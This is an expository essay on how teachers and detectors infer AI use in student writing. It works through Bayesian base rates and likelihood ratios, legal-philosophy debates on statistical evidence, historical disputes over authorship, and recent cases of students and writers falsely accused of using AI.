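The most direct test of the mismatch inference would keep the text the same and change only what readers believe about the writer's ability. Researchers could give two groups of teachers the same essay, telling one group that the student usually gets 55 and the other that the student usually gets 80. If the first group suspected AI more often, the difference could come only from what the teachers were told about the student's grades.

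No published experiment seems to have done this. Kadoma and colleagues varied names and photographs. Fleckenstein and colleagues varied the quality of the essays but told the teachers nothing about individual writers. *Teacher Biases and AI*, a registered experiment, attaches different names to the same handwritten student script, but it measures how teachers grade it, not whether they suspect AI.

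Such an experiment would show how much a low baseline adds to a teacher's suspicion, but not whether the extra suspicion is justified. Testing that would require essays of known origin from students with known earlier marks. Researchers could ask students with different averages to write one essay alone under observation, with plenty of time and sources, and another with a chatbot. Teachers would then judge the essays with and without seeing the earlier marks. If the marks helped them catch more of the chatbot essays without accusing more of the students who had done better than usual on their own, that would support inferring AI use from a mismatch.

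## How likely is it that a flagged writer used AI?

Researchers test detectors and readers on texts whose origin they already know. A teacher has the reverse problem: a flag or a suspicion, and a text of unknown origin. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(AI | flag) = [P(AI) × P(flag | AI)] ÷ [P(AI) × P(flag | AI) + P(human) × P(flag | human)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(AI) is the base rate, P(flag | AI) is the sensitivity and P(flag | human) is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction represents correct flags and the bottom represents all flags, so the result is the share of flags that are correct.

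Schnell works this out for 10,000 essays and an imaginary detector that flags 95 percent of AI-generated essays and 5 percent of human ones.

| | 1% of essays are AI-generated | 50% are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays | 100 | 5,000 |
| AI essays flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Human essays | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Human essays flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 95% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But the first column has 99 human essays for every AI one, so the detector flags more human essays than AI essays, even though it flags only a small share of the human essays and nearly all the AI ones.

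The same calculation is quicker in odds. The detector's likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5 = 19, and a base rate of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying them gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of 16 percent. Odds also help in interpreting a score such as "98 percent AI". If a company calibrated the score on a collection that was half AI, 98 percent means odds of 49 to 1, and the text's likelihood ratio is also 49 because the starting odds were even. In a class where 1 percent of essays are AI-generated, the same score would mean odds of 49 to 99, or a probability of about 33 percent.

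### The essay marked 80

About 8 percent of the law students in the pre-chatbot data had a gap of 25 points or more between unsupervised and supervised work. Nobody knows how often students who use AI have a gap that large, so suppose it is 30 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays were written with AI, and the gap appears in 30 of those and in 72 of the other 900. A student whose essay shows the gap then has a 30 in 102 chance of having used AI, or about 29 percent. If 500 of the essays were written with AI, the gap would appear at the same rates in 150 of those and 40 of the others, and the chance would be about 79 percent.

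The assumed 30 percent could easily be wrong. A student who averages 85 can't gain 25 points on a 100-point scale, and a student who asks a chatbot for an essay worth their usual 55 shows no gap. But a large gap might be common among weak students who hand in a chatbot's best work.

| AI users who show the gap | Likelihood ratio | Chance of AI use, 10% base rate | Chance of AI use, 50% base rate |
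|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 6% | 38% |
| 8% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 1.9 | 17% | 65% |
| 30% | 3.75 | 29% | 79% |
| 60% | 7.5 | 45% | 88% |
| 100% | 12.5 | 58% | 93% |

The last row gives the highest possible likelihood ratio, which assumes that every AI user produces such a gap. Even then, if 10 percent of students used AI, about two in five of the students a teacher flagged would be honest. A likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of honest people who show the same sign. In the law unit where 43 percent of students had a 25-point gap, the maximum would be about 2.3 if those students were honest, so a gap there would be weak evidence of AI use at best.

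These figures also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat all gaps of 25 points or more alike, and the essay marked 80 only just qualifies. Suppose honest students' gaps follow the law school's bell curve, and AI users' gaps follow a curve of the same width, shifted up so that 30 percent of them reach 25 points. A gap of exactly 25 points is then only about 2.3 times as likely for an AI user as for an honest student, and the two probabilities drop from 29 and 79 percent to about 20 and 69 percent.

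### Stronger and weaker evidence

This table applies the same arithmetic to several kinds of evidence. The figures for the two suspicions come from the tests of human readers. The strict detector wrongly flags 0.3 percent of human essays, which was GPTZero's highest rate in any year before ChatGPT on the master's applications at its strictest setting. Its 90 percent detection rate for AI essays is an assumption.

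| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | 1% base rate | 10% base rate | 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An experienced teacher's suspicion | 1.4 | 1% | 13% | 58% |
| A gap of 25 points or more | 3.75 | 4% | 29% | 79% |
| A trained marker's suspicion | 6.3 | 6% | 41% | 86% |
| Schnell's imaginary detector | 19 | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| A strict commercial detector | 300 | 75% | 97% | 99.7% |

A flag from the strict detector is stronger evidence of AI use than anything else in the table, but a quarter of these flags are still wrong where AI text is very rare.

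The absence of a flag is harder to interpret because Pangram misses far more text from some models than from others. It missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer. If AI use was as likely as not beforehand, the absence of a flag lowers its probability to 6 percent for a student who had only GPT-5 and to 44 percent for one who had Muse-Glimmer.

One half of the ratio, the chance that an honest writer would be flagged, is often a guess. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tried to catch students who copy from chatbots by altering the pictures in multiple-choice questions. The changes were slight enough that people could still answer normally, but chatbots tended to pick a particular wrong answer. A student who copies throughout a 20-question assignment will reproduce many of those wrong answers.

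How strongly a match suggests copying depends on how often honest students would make the same mistakes. Five researchers estimated this for each question, and Braun and colleagues used the highest estimates. With those estimates, the test would catch at least 95 percent of copiers and flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. If 1 percent of students copied, a flagged student would have at least a 93 percent chance of being a copier. Braun and colleagues then assumed, more cautiously, that honest students pick the planted answer half the time. The false positive rate rose to about 2 percent, and the chance that a flagged student had copied fell to about 32 percent. If 5 percent of students copied, that chance fell from 98.6 to 70.8 percent. Both calculations used the same questions, but Braun and colleagues reset the cut-off for a flag to match the new assumption.

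### The base rate of what?

These calculations need a base rate, and the available ones differ widely. Gorichanaz (2023), in *Accused*, cites a review in which an average of 3.5 percent of students since 1978 admitted to contract cheating, meaning paying someone else to do their work. In studies since 2014, the average was 15.7 percent. Gorichanaz also notes that in many studies more than 75 percent of students admit to some kind of cheating. Braun and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9 percent of students who use generative AI commit misconduct with it. In the UK student survey, 12 percent had included AI text directly in assessed work, and 94 percent had used AI to help with it.

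| Definition | Base rate | Chance after a 25-point gap, if the ratio stays at 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract cheating, since 1978 | 3.5% | 12% |
| Misconduct among students who use AI | 9% | 27% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 34% |
| Contract cheating, since 2014 | 15.7% | 41% |
| Any cheating | 75% | 92% |
| Any AI help | 94% | 98% |

The last two rows overstate the evidence from the gap because they keep the likelihood ratio at 3.75. The ratio falls towards 1 as the definition of AI use widens, since a student who once had a chatbot explain a concept is hardly more likely than anyone else to score 25 points above their average on this essay. The 94 percent then stays at about 94, so the gap adds almost nothing.

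All the rates in the table count people, so the rates for essays would be lower.

### Many essays, many chances

Even a small error rate can make a false flag fairly likely over a whole degree. An honest student who hands in 70 pieces of work, each with a 1 percent chance of a false flag, has a 50.5 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once, according to Ardito (2023) in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*.

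If half of honest students collect a flag at some point, having one on record can at most double the odds that a student has used AI. Several flags would be much stronger evidence, because fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest students in Ardito's example would get five or more during a degree.

That last figure depends on the errors being random, as Ardito assumes. Suppose instead that one student in ten has a style that the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of the time, and that it never wrongly flags anyone else. The average false positive rate is still 1 percent, but 90 percent of honest students finish their degree without a flag, while the rest get about seven each. A panel that took seven flags as proof would punish those students for how they write.

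Teachers can create the same problem within a single case. A teacher who already suspects a student may run the essay through five websites, or go back through last year's work. If each of five detectors wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest essays, and their errors were unrelated, an honest essay would have a 23 percent chance of at least one flag. If the teacher reports only the site that flagged the essay, the chance of a false flag looks like 5 percent.

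### When two suspicions share a cause

If a detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 19 and a teacher's suspicion has one of 4, the two can be multiplied to give 76 only if the detector and the teacher make their mistakes independently. They may not, because fluent, conventional prose may well mislead both.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 honest essays are unusually fluent. The detector wrongly flags 40 of the fluent essays and 10 of the other 900, or 5 percent overall. The teacher wrongly suspects 60 of the fluent essays and 90 of the others, or 15 percent overall. If the errors were independent, about 7 or 8 honest essays would be both flagged and suspected. But the errors cluster among the fluent essays, so about 25 are both flagged and suspected, 24 of them fluent.

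Take 1,000 AI essays, of which the detector flags 950 and the teacher suspects 600. If the two judgments are independent for these essays, 570 are both flagged and suspected. The combined ratio is then 570 ÷ 25, or about 23, instead of the 76 that comes from multiplying the two separate ratios. With a base rate of 10 percent, the chance of AI use is 72 percent, compared with 89 percent if the ratios were multiplied.

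The TOEFL essays show how large this effect can be. The seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, at most 3 essays would have been flagged by all seven, but 18 were. A teacher who checked one of those 18 with every detector would have gotten seven false positives.

The mark and the teacher's suspicion are even more closely related, since a surprisingly good essay is often what makes the teacher suspicious. Treating "it's far above her average" and "it doesn't sound like her" as two pieces of evidence may count the same thing twice. New information comes from another source, such as a draft or a conversation. Schnell compares a detector, which has only the finished text, with an interviewer, who can choose each question based on the last answer. The interviewer can ask questions that someone who wrote the essay and someone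 who didn't would probably answer differently.

### One gap, two nationalities

A teacher could also take the base rate from a narrower group than the whole class. In the 2025 applications to the master's program, 69.3 percent of international applicants and 38.6 percent of domestic ones had at least one flagged essay. With those figures as base rates, an international applicant with a 25-point gap would have an 89 percent chance of having used AI, and a domestic applicant with the same gap would have a 70 percent chance. Because the gaps are equal, the whole difference comes from where the applicants are from.

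These base rates are wrong for judging a single essay, because each applicant wrote five. Isley and colleagues' figures for 2025 imply that applicants with any flagged essay had about 2.6 flagged essays on average. If that average held for both groups, about 36 percent of international applicants' essays and 20 percent of domestic applicants' essays involved AI. With these rates, the same gap implies a 68 percent chance of AI use for an international applicant's essay and a 49 percent chance for a domestic applicant's.

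The likelihood ratio may also depend on the group, since second-language writers who don't use AI probably have larger gaps. If they show a 25-point gap twice as often as native speakers who don't use AI, and AI users' gaps are the same in both groups, the probability that the international applicant used AI drops from 68 to 52 percent, close to the domestic applicant's 49. Adjusting the base rate for nationality but not the likelihood ratio would then overstate the probability that international applicants used AI.

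Nationality is also only one way to group applicants. Isley and colleagues found that younger applicants used AI more, while undergraduate major made little difference. Every applicant belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of AI use, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which one to use. The narrowest group is the most relevant, but it may contain so few people that its measured rate is mostly noise.

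Most people feel uneasy about the 89 percent figure even if they accept the arithmetic. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether that unease is justified.

### The rodeo

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid, and no tickets or witnesses to show who did. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. There is a 50.1 percent chance that he didn't pay, and civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so the organisers should apparently win. Cohen thinks this is plainly unjust. By the same reasoning, they could sue everyone and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid.

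Cohen blames the assumption that the two sides share a fixed amount of proof, so that whatever one side lacks, the other has. He would judge the strength of each side's case separately. The organisers have shown nothing about this spectator in particular, and his own lack of proof doesn't strengthen their case.

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, replies that the example misdescribes courts, which start with a particular act and ask whether the defendant did it. There were 501 climbs over the fence, each at its own time and place, and without other evidence the chance that this spectator made any particular one of them is 1 in 1,000. The organisers haven't specified which climb they mean, so the paradox disappears.

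This objection matters for the applications. The 69 percent was the chance that an international applicant had used AI in at least one of five essays. For a specified essay, the chance was about 36 percent. But Schauer's reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because a teacher who points to one essay has already specified the act. Schauer accepts that a puzzle remains in such cases.

Schauer also doubts that the law should always insist on proof of a particular act. Suppose four women independently accuse a man of assault, and each accusation is 80 percent likely to be true. A court might acquit him four times, although the chance that he committed at least one assault is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84 percent. This reasoning is weaker for a student with four suspicious essays, because four essays by one person are much less independent than four accusers who don't know each other. If each suspicion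 is 80 percent likely to be right but the student's style caused all four, the chance that she used AI at least once may be little higher than 80 percent.

### Evidence with a cause

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes two men, Tice and Simonson, who separately shoot at a victim. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson 5, and a single pellet is fatal. There is a 95 percent chance that this pellet was Tice's, yet convicting him of murder on that basis seems wrong.

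Thomson thinks the case lacks evidence with a suitable causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. If the red taxi company had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain the accident. The number of red taxis in town doesn't help explain the accident, and the color of the taxi involved doesn't explain that number.

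On this account, a 25-point gap is evidence about the individual, however weak, because AI use would explain it. The internet connection that the school left on in the GCSE case is also evidence, since it would help to explain how the candidate got an AI answer. Nationality is harder to classify, because writing in a second language makes AI help more tempting, which looks a little like the drunken party. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) counts a motive if it belongs to the facts of the case, such as a documented quarrel with the victim. By that test, a student's message asking a friend how to get this essay done by Friday would count, but a general temptation shared by thousands of people would not.

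Thomson argues that the connection matters even when the odds are the same, because a jury that convicts Tice by counting pellets would be right only by luck. She compares it to telling a friend who holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery that you know he will lose. You'd probably be right, but you wouldn't know, and he would have reason to complain if he threw his tickets away relying on you. People rely on a jury's verdict in the same way when they punish the defendant.

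*Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) raises the usual objection that all evidence is ultimately probabilistic. The philosopher Ross notes that even an eyewitness's reliability could be estimated from a reference class, by how often such witnesses are wrong. Thomson accepts that eyewitnesses may be less reliable than good statistics. She claims that individual evidence adds a connection to the event, and that we can use statistics to decide how confident to be in that connection. The weakness of this reply is that even a poor connection counts as one. An experienced teacher's suspicion concerns this student's essay, but with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 it is nearly worthless as evidence.

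### Would you have believed it anyway?

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right 70 percent of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the local buses. Courts usually accept the first as proof in a civil case and reject the second.

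Enoch and colleagues explain the difference with a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market shares would have been the same. Similarly, an applicant who wrote every word of her essay would still be international, so a reader who suspects her for being international would have suspected her anyway. A suspicion based on the gap is more sensitive, because 92 percent of honest students don't show one.

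Enoch and colleagues, who developed this account, deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask whether you would rather your children live under a legal system whose convictions always rest on knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and call the other choice a kind of fetishism. They defend the law's caution on practical grounds instead. If a court would convict you whether or not you broke the law, the threat of punishment gives you no reason to obey. Similarly, an honest applicant who expects readers to assume that she used AI has less reason to write her own essay.

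Critics have attacked sensitivity too. Michael Pardo prefers a related condition called safety, roughly that the belief couldn't easily have been false, and Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply to him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Applying sensitivity to essays raises a more practical difficulty. The 89 percent figure combined nationality with a gap, and without the gap nobody would have accused the applicant. Sensitivity therefore counts against accusing someone because of her nationality alone, but it doesn't clearly forbid letting nationality decide an otherwise uncertain case.

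### Judging a person by a group

The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that statistics can't give us knowledge of guilt because they don't rule out relevant alternatives. Here, one such alternative is that the applicant is among the 31 percent of international applicants with no flagged essay. Other critics, whom Di Bello and colleagues cite, object on more openly moral grounds that judging people by their group fails to treat them as agents who make their own choices.

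The obvious reply to Moss is that no evidence rules out every alternative. A detector's flag, for example, could be a false positive. If ruling out an alternative only means making it improbable enough, the argument seems to lead back to probability. Di Bello and colleagues try to defend the intuition in probabilistic terms. They argue that a profile supports the claim that someone does this kind of thing, but not that they did it on this occasion.

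Di Bello and colleagues' main example is *United States v. Vue*, in which two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis faced drug charges after a package of drugs arrived at their address. People of Hmong ancestry made up 6 percent of the local population but were involved in 95 percent of the smuggling cases, a ratio of about 15. If the package alone made guilt 50 percent likely, taking the brothers' ancestry into account would raise that above 90 percent. Di Bello and colleagues say this step is unjustified because the 95 percent is an average over many kinds of smuggling and may not hold for this one.

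They illustrate the point with burglary. Suppose that 74 percent of all burglars have earlier convictions, but only 40 percent of those who burgle wealthy areas by day. If 1 percent of the population has a conviction, the overall ratio is 74, while the right ratio for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area would be 40, which is still very strong evidence. The example shows that a group statistic may be inaccurate for a particular case, but not that it is worthless. The objection is also weaker for the applications, where the rates come from the same program, year and set of essay questions.

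Di Bello and colleagues are more persuasive about blame. They contrast a person who becomes more alert in a high-crime neighbourhood with a robbery victim who grabs the nearest passer-by of a certain ethnicity. The first person takes a precaution without accusing anyone, while the second blames someone without any evidence about the robbery. Similarly, an admissions office can reasonably redesign its essays because most applicants use AI, without concluding anything about a particular applicant.

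### The case for using every statistic

Enoch and colleagues are among those who still defend using statistics. They argue that people are entitled to procedures that don't make too many mistakes, and that statistics can reduce mistakes. They also reject the complaint that using statistics punishes people for belonging to a group, because a court punishes the defendant for the crime, whatever evidence it relies on.

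Suppose a school accuses anyone whose chance of having used AI exceeds 80 percent. If it uses separate base rates of 69.3 percent for international applicants and 38.6 percent for domestic ones, a 25-point gap means an 89 percent chance for an international applicant and a 70 percent chance for a domestic one. The school therefore accuses only international applicants, including 80 of every 1,000 honest ones. If it ignores nationality and uses the combined base rate of 56.1 percent, the chance is 83 percent for anyone with that gap, and the school falsely accuses 80 of every 1,000 honest applicants in each group. Ignoring nationality treats the two groups more equally but harms more innocent people.

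The defenders have a point about accuracy, and their critics have one about the people harmed for its sake. Courts usually side with the critics. In 1980, however, a Michigan court held the rental firm Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with its logo because Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) describes the more usual reaction. If 60 percent of self-employed people cheat on their taxes, 0.60 is a fair price for a bet that a particular one does, but no judge would convict that person on this figure.

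Estimating the chance that a flagged writer used AI requires a base rate. The choice of base rate matters most when the evidence about the essay itself is weak. With a likelihood ratio of 3.75, switching from the domestic to the international rate raises the chance of AI use from 49 to 68 percent. With the strict detector's ratio of 300, the same switch raises the chance only from 98.7 to 99.4 percent. If an applicant's nationality would change a school's decision, the school needs better evidence about the essay.

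## What happens to writers who are wrongly accused?

A wrongly accused writer may lose a grade, a job or a reputation, and usually has to do most of the work of correcting the mistake. Long before chatbots existed, readers doubted whether some authors had written their own work. Those older cases are useful because historians have had time to find out who was right, which seldom happens with a student's appeal.

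### Authors doubted before AI

Slave traders brought Phillis Wheatley from West Africa to Boston when she was about seven. The family who bought her had her tutored in Latin and English literature, and she began writing poems in her teens. In 1772 a ship's captain tried and failed to sell a manuscript of them in London. A Boston merchant explained that people there were "not crediting ye performance to be by a Negro". The book came out in London the next year, with a statement by 18 prominent Bostonians, including the governor and John Hancock. Sullivan (2026), in *Constitutional Voices*, quotes their assurance that the poems "were (as we verily believe) written by Phillis".

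Wheatley probably never faced the eighteen signers in an oral examination, although that is the best-known account of how they came to sign. Gates (2003), in *Phillis Wheatley on Trial*, imagined her walking into a room, perhaps in Boston's Town Hall, to face them all. Brooks (2010), in *Our Phillis, Ourselves*, points out that no record of such a meeting exists. The statement says that "some of the best Judges" had examined Wheatley, but not that the signers were those judges. It is dated 28 October 1772, when a political emergency had drawn Boston's leading men to a town meeting. According to the merchant's letter, Wheatley "had a paper drawn up & signd", and Brooks thinks that she or an associate collected the signatures around that meeting.

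Wheatley's biographer Vincent Carretta also doubts that the examination took place. He suspects that the signers moved in the same circles as her owners and came to believe she wrote her poems by meeting her over time. If so, they relied on the kind of knowledge a teacher has after a year of talking to a student, and Wheatley had to gather their support herself.

Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and published his *Narrative* in 1845. A. C. C. Thompson, a slaveholder's son from the same neighbourhood, denounced the book as a collection of lies in a letter to a Delaware newspaper, according to an edition of Douglass's papers on FromThePage, a transcription site. Thompson refused to believe that the young man he remembered had written it. Blassingame's *Introduction to Volume One* quotes an observer who had known Douglass in those years as "an unlearned, and rather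 ordinary negro".

Douglass replied from Scotland in January 1846. In a passage printed in Bulldozia's *Perth*, a history of his visit to the city, he reminded Thompson that he had hardly dared to lift his head when they met on the road. If they met now, he wrote, "you would see a great change in me". The mismatch was real, but it had innocent causes. Thompson's impression of Douglass was at least seven years old, and it came from a place where a slave had good reason to hide what he knew. A Perth newspaper reported that Douglass had learned to read at the risk of his life. Since his escape, he had read the abolitionist press and dozens of other fugitives' stories, and had spent years giving speeches.

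Most people who doubted that Harriet Jacobs wrote her own book did so after her death, so she could not answer them. She published *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* in 1861 under a pen name. Alyssa Bellows, interviewed in *Behind the Resilience of Harriet Jacobs* (Marshall and Franco, 2022), notes that Jacobs was the recognised author in her lifetime. Later, many readers believed that the book's white editor, Lydia Maria Child, had written it, and many took it for a novel. Bellows thinks this may be partly because the story is so hard to imagine. Jacobs hid for nearly seven years in a crawl space above her grandmother's porch.

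In 1987, ninety years after Jacobs died, the scholar Jean Fagan Yellin established that Jacobs wrote the book and that it was an autobiography. Harvard Gazette's *Up from slavery* (2004) describes how Yellin followed a thin trail of papers from Rochester, New York, to a letter by Jacobs at Smith College and then to archives in North Carolina. Yellin's research on Jacobs took three decades and turned up more than 900 documents, according to UNC Press' *The Harriet Jacobs Family Papers*.

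### The child who wrote under observation

Minou Drouet was eight in 1955, when a Paris publisher privately printed some of her poems and letters. The French press argued for months about whether her adoptive mother, Claude, had written them. The women's weekly *Elle* denounced her as a fake, according to Time. A newspaper asked the surrealist André Breton to judge the texts, and he replied that no child of that age, "or even older", could have written them alone. Atelier André Breton's *Madame Drouet's Great Undertaking* reproduces his verdict. Handwriting experts disagreed, with two judging the script genuine and two judging it forged.

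In early 1956 the French society of authors, composers and music publishers tested Minou Drouet. The judges removed the telephone from an office and left her there alone with a choice of two topics. In 25 minutes she wrote a few dozen lines about the Paris sky, and they admitted her as a member (Gottlieb, 2012, *Minou Drouet*).

Few accused writers get such a clean test, and it still did not end the argument. Quennell (1957), in *L'Affaire Minou*, accepted that Drouet wrote her own poems but suspected that her adoptive mother, Claude, had shaped them without either of them realising it, even though Claude's own published verse was said to be entirely different in style. Half a century after the affair, some French people still told Gottlieb that it had been a hoax. The test showed that Drouet could write that sort of poem on demand, which makes it much more believable that she wrote the earlier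 ones but does not prove it, because the judges had not watched her write those.

During the affair, reporters besieged the house, and she wrote to her publisher's wife, "I wish I were dead." She lost the urge to write at fourteen, but nobody knows whether the affair contributed to that.

### When the doubters were right

Readers of slave narratives had some reason to be careful. Blassingame says that journalists fabricated many personal accounts in the nineteenth century, and that true stories had to compete with "fiction parading as truth". *The Slave: or Memoirs of Archy Moore*, published in 1836 as a slave's autobiography, was a novel by Richard Hildreth, a white historian.

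The poems of Thomas Rowley prompted both a correct mismatch inference and a false one. In the 1760s Thomas Chatterton, a teenager in Bristol, wrote verse that he attributed to Rowley, a fifteenth-century priest. The scholar Thomas Tyrwhitt showed that the language was wrong for the period and correctly concluded that Chatterton had written the poems. Rowley's defenders argued, wrongly, that a poor boy from a charity school could not have written anything so good.

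These stories are a biased sample, so they don't show that such suspicions are usually wrong or prejudiced. We remember Wheatley, Douglass and Jacobs because they wrote important books and somebody could prove they had written them. If a doubted writer left no letters for a scholar to find, we probably still believe the doubters. Ordinary frauds are missing too, since hardly anyone keeps a record when an editor turns down a ghostwritten manuscript.

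### Accusations since ChatGPT

Bryan Drost's case is the closest modern parallel to the older cases. He works in school administration and spent five years leading his state's work on student data privacy. His university removed him from an online graduate course after he submitted a 15-page paper on the law and ethics of AI in schools. His professor wrote in an email that the paper was "too well researched, too sophisticated, and too thorough" for a beginning-level course. Drost tells the story in ISTE+ASCD's *I Got Kicked Out of Class for Writing Too Well* (2026).

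At the hearing, the professor also pointed to Drost's lengthy citations and impeccable grammar. Drost showed the panel his CV, screenshots of his writing history, articles he had annotated over the years, and a video of himself speaking on the subject. The panel and the professor withdrew their claims. The professor had compared Drost with a typical beginner, but he was experienced despite being enrolled as a beginner.

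In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, Mingay (2026), a lecturer, describes a similar experience with a journal. The editor told him that detection software had found "unusually high fluency, uniformity, and consistency" in a paper he had co-written, and wanted a major rewrite. The editor also referred to the paper by the title of an unrelated study, so he may have checked the wrong one. Mingay ran his paper through ChatGPT, which described it as "messy" and probably human. ChatGPT's assessment is poor evidence, and the editor's evidence may have been poor too. The editor rejected the paper.

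William Quarterman's professor at the University of California, Davis, suspected his take-home history midterm because the answer seemed too general, not because it seemed too good. She ran it through a detector, gave him a zero and referred him to the university's disciplinary office. He had written the essay in Google Docs, which saved a time-stamped record of two or three hours' work. His family also showed that the detector flagged Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech and parts of Genesis. The university cleared him, according to Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*.

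Moira Olmsted was studying online to become a teacher at Central Methodist University in 2023 when she got a zero for a reading summary. Her instructor had relied on an AI detector. Olmsted replied that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way. Her grade was changed, but the instructor warned her that another flag would count as plagiarism (Davalos and Yin, 2024, *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*). The warning is harsh because, if her ordinary style caused the flag, it is likely to cause another.

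Leigh Burrell, at the University of Houston-Downtown, got a zero on a mock cover letter worth 15 percent of her grade in a required course after Turnitin flagged it. Holtermann (2025), in *A new headache for honest students*, reports that her editing history showed two days of drafting and revising. DevX's *Students recording homework sessions to counter AI accusations* reports that she sent the department 15 pages of time-stamped screenshots and notes and got the grade back.

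Not everyone gets the decision reversed. Marley Stevens, at the University of North Georgia, says that a disciplinary hearing put her on probation for a year over an essay she had only run through Grammarly's standard spelling and grammar checks. Davalos and Yin tested Grammarly and found that those checks barely changed a detector's score, while its "improve" function could change the result from fully human to fully AI. The basic checks therefore probably don't explain the flag. The detector may have made a mistake, or Stevens may have had more help than she described.

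Professional writers have fewer ways to appeal. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent writing samples to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged them. McGraw lost the chance to write the full proposal. The client told NPR that she had screened the samples but chose another writer for experience and fit (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026).

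These accounts differ in how much anyone besides the accused has confirmed:

| Writer | Outcome | What others confirmed | What rests on the writer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drost | Back in the class | Nothing in the published account | The emails, the hearing and the result |
| Mingay | Paper rejected | Nothing, and he doesn't name the journal | The editor's messages, and that he used no AI |
| Quarterman | Cleared | Little in the published account | The professor's reasons, and that he had never used ChatGPT |
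| Olmsted | Grade changed, with a warning | Reporters saw emails about the dispute | That she used no AI |
| Burrell | Grade restored | *The New York Times* reviewed her editing history | Very little |
| Stevens | A year's probation | The software company took her side | That she used only basic checks |
| McGraw | Did not get the job | The client confirmed the screening | That she used no AI, and that the flags cost her the job |

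Burrell's case is the best documented. A sceptic could doubt the others, sometimes correctly, because a person who had used AI would tell the same story. Reporters look for people with a convincing defence, so these cases are weak evidence of how often accusations are false. Gorichanaz collected 49 Reddit posts by students accused of using ChatGPT. Most of the students said the accusation was false, but people who feel wronged are more likely to post, and nobody could check their claims.

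None of the published accounts mentions an accuser comparing the disputed text with the writer's earlier work. Most accusations began with a detector, and the teachers who relied on their own judgment went by their idea of what students in general write. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce instead asked ChatGPT, and accused a class of graduating seniors after it wrongly answered that it had written their papers. The university temporarily withheld diplomas from several of them, according to reports in the AI Incident Database.

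### What it costs to be accused

With a zero on 15 percent of the course, Burrell could have scored at most 85. A suspension can delay a degree and the job that depends on it. It can also put an international student's visa at risk, since student visas usually depend on staying enrolled. Even a short delay can matter, as it did for the Texas seniors who had already attended their graduation ceremony.

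Wrongly accused writers also have the work of proving a negative. The critic Roland Barthes, commenting on Drouet, wrote a line she quoted years later: "One can prove imposture; never authenticity." This is a little too strong, because a document's editing history can make honest authorship very likely, and a forensic linguist's report helped the London student called Emily. But the accused writer does almost all the work. Burrell needed 15 pages to answer an accusation, although pasting an essay into a detector takes seconds.

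The evidence also has to exist before the accusation. Quarterman was lucky to have written in a program that saved his changes. Many students now take precautions. Some record their screens for hours while doing homework. Olmsted recorded herself working, and Nathan Mendoza, a chemical engineering student in San Diego, told Davalos and Yin that he spends most of his time on an assignment adjusting the wording so that a detector won't flag it.

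Quarterman remembers crying and then having a panic attack when he saw the accusation. Gorichanaz cites a study by Pitt and colleagues of students who had gone through a disciplinary process for suspected contract cheating. The students described it as among the hardest experiences of their lives. They kept it secret where they could, worried about every later assignment, and felt that it had damaged their reputation with classmates and teachers. Their distress suggests that the process itself is a heavy penalty, even for an honest student whom the panel clears. It isn't evidence of innocence, because some of the students had cheated and some had not.

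Clearing a student doesn't always repair the relationship with the professor. Ken Sahib, who grew up mostly in Italy and speaks several languages, got a zero on a reading summary at Berkeley College in New York. He eventually passed the course, but he and the professor "barely spoke" after that. Drost asked his professor for a meeting to break the ice, which few undergraduates would do.

### Writing worse on purpose

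McGraw has stopped using em dashes, which she learned to use in journalism school. She also avoids certain words and constructions, and sometimes leaves out a comma, hoping the inconsistency will look human. Olmsted tried changing her vocabulary and syntax. Mendoza has changed his writing too, and thinks it sounds worse. Mingay anticipated this problem when his editor asked him to rewrite a paper because it was too fluent, and he wondered whether he was supposed to make it less well written.

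There are no good figures for how many people write worse on purpose to avoid being accused, and a few vivid interviews could make it seem more common than it is. But the incentive is clear, and it works against the purpose of schools, because the safest choice for a student who has learned to write clear, well-organised paragraphs is to write slightly worse.

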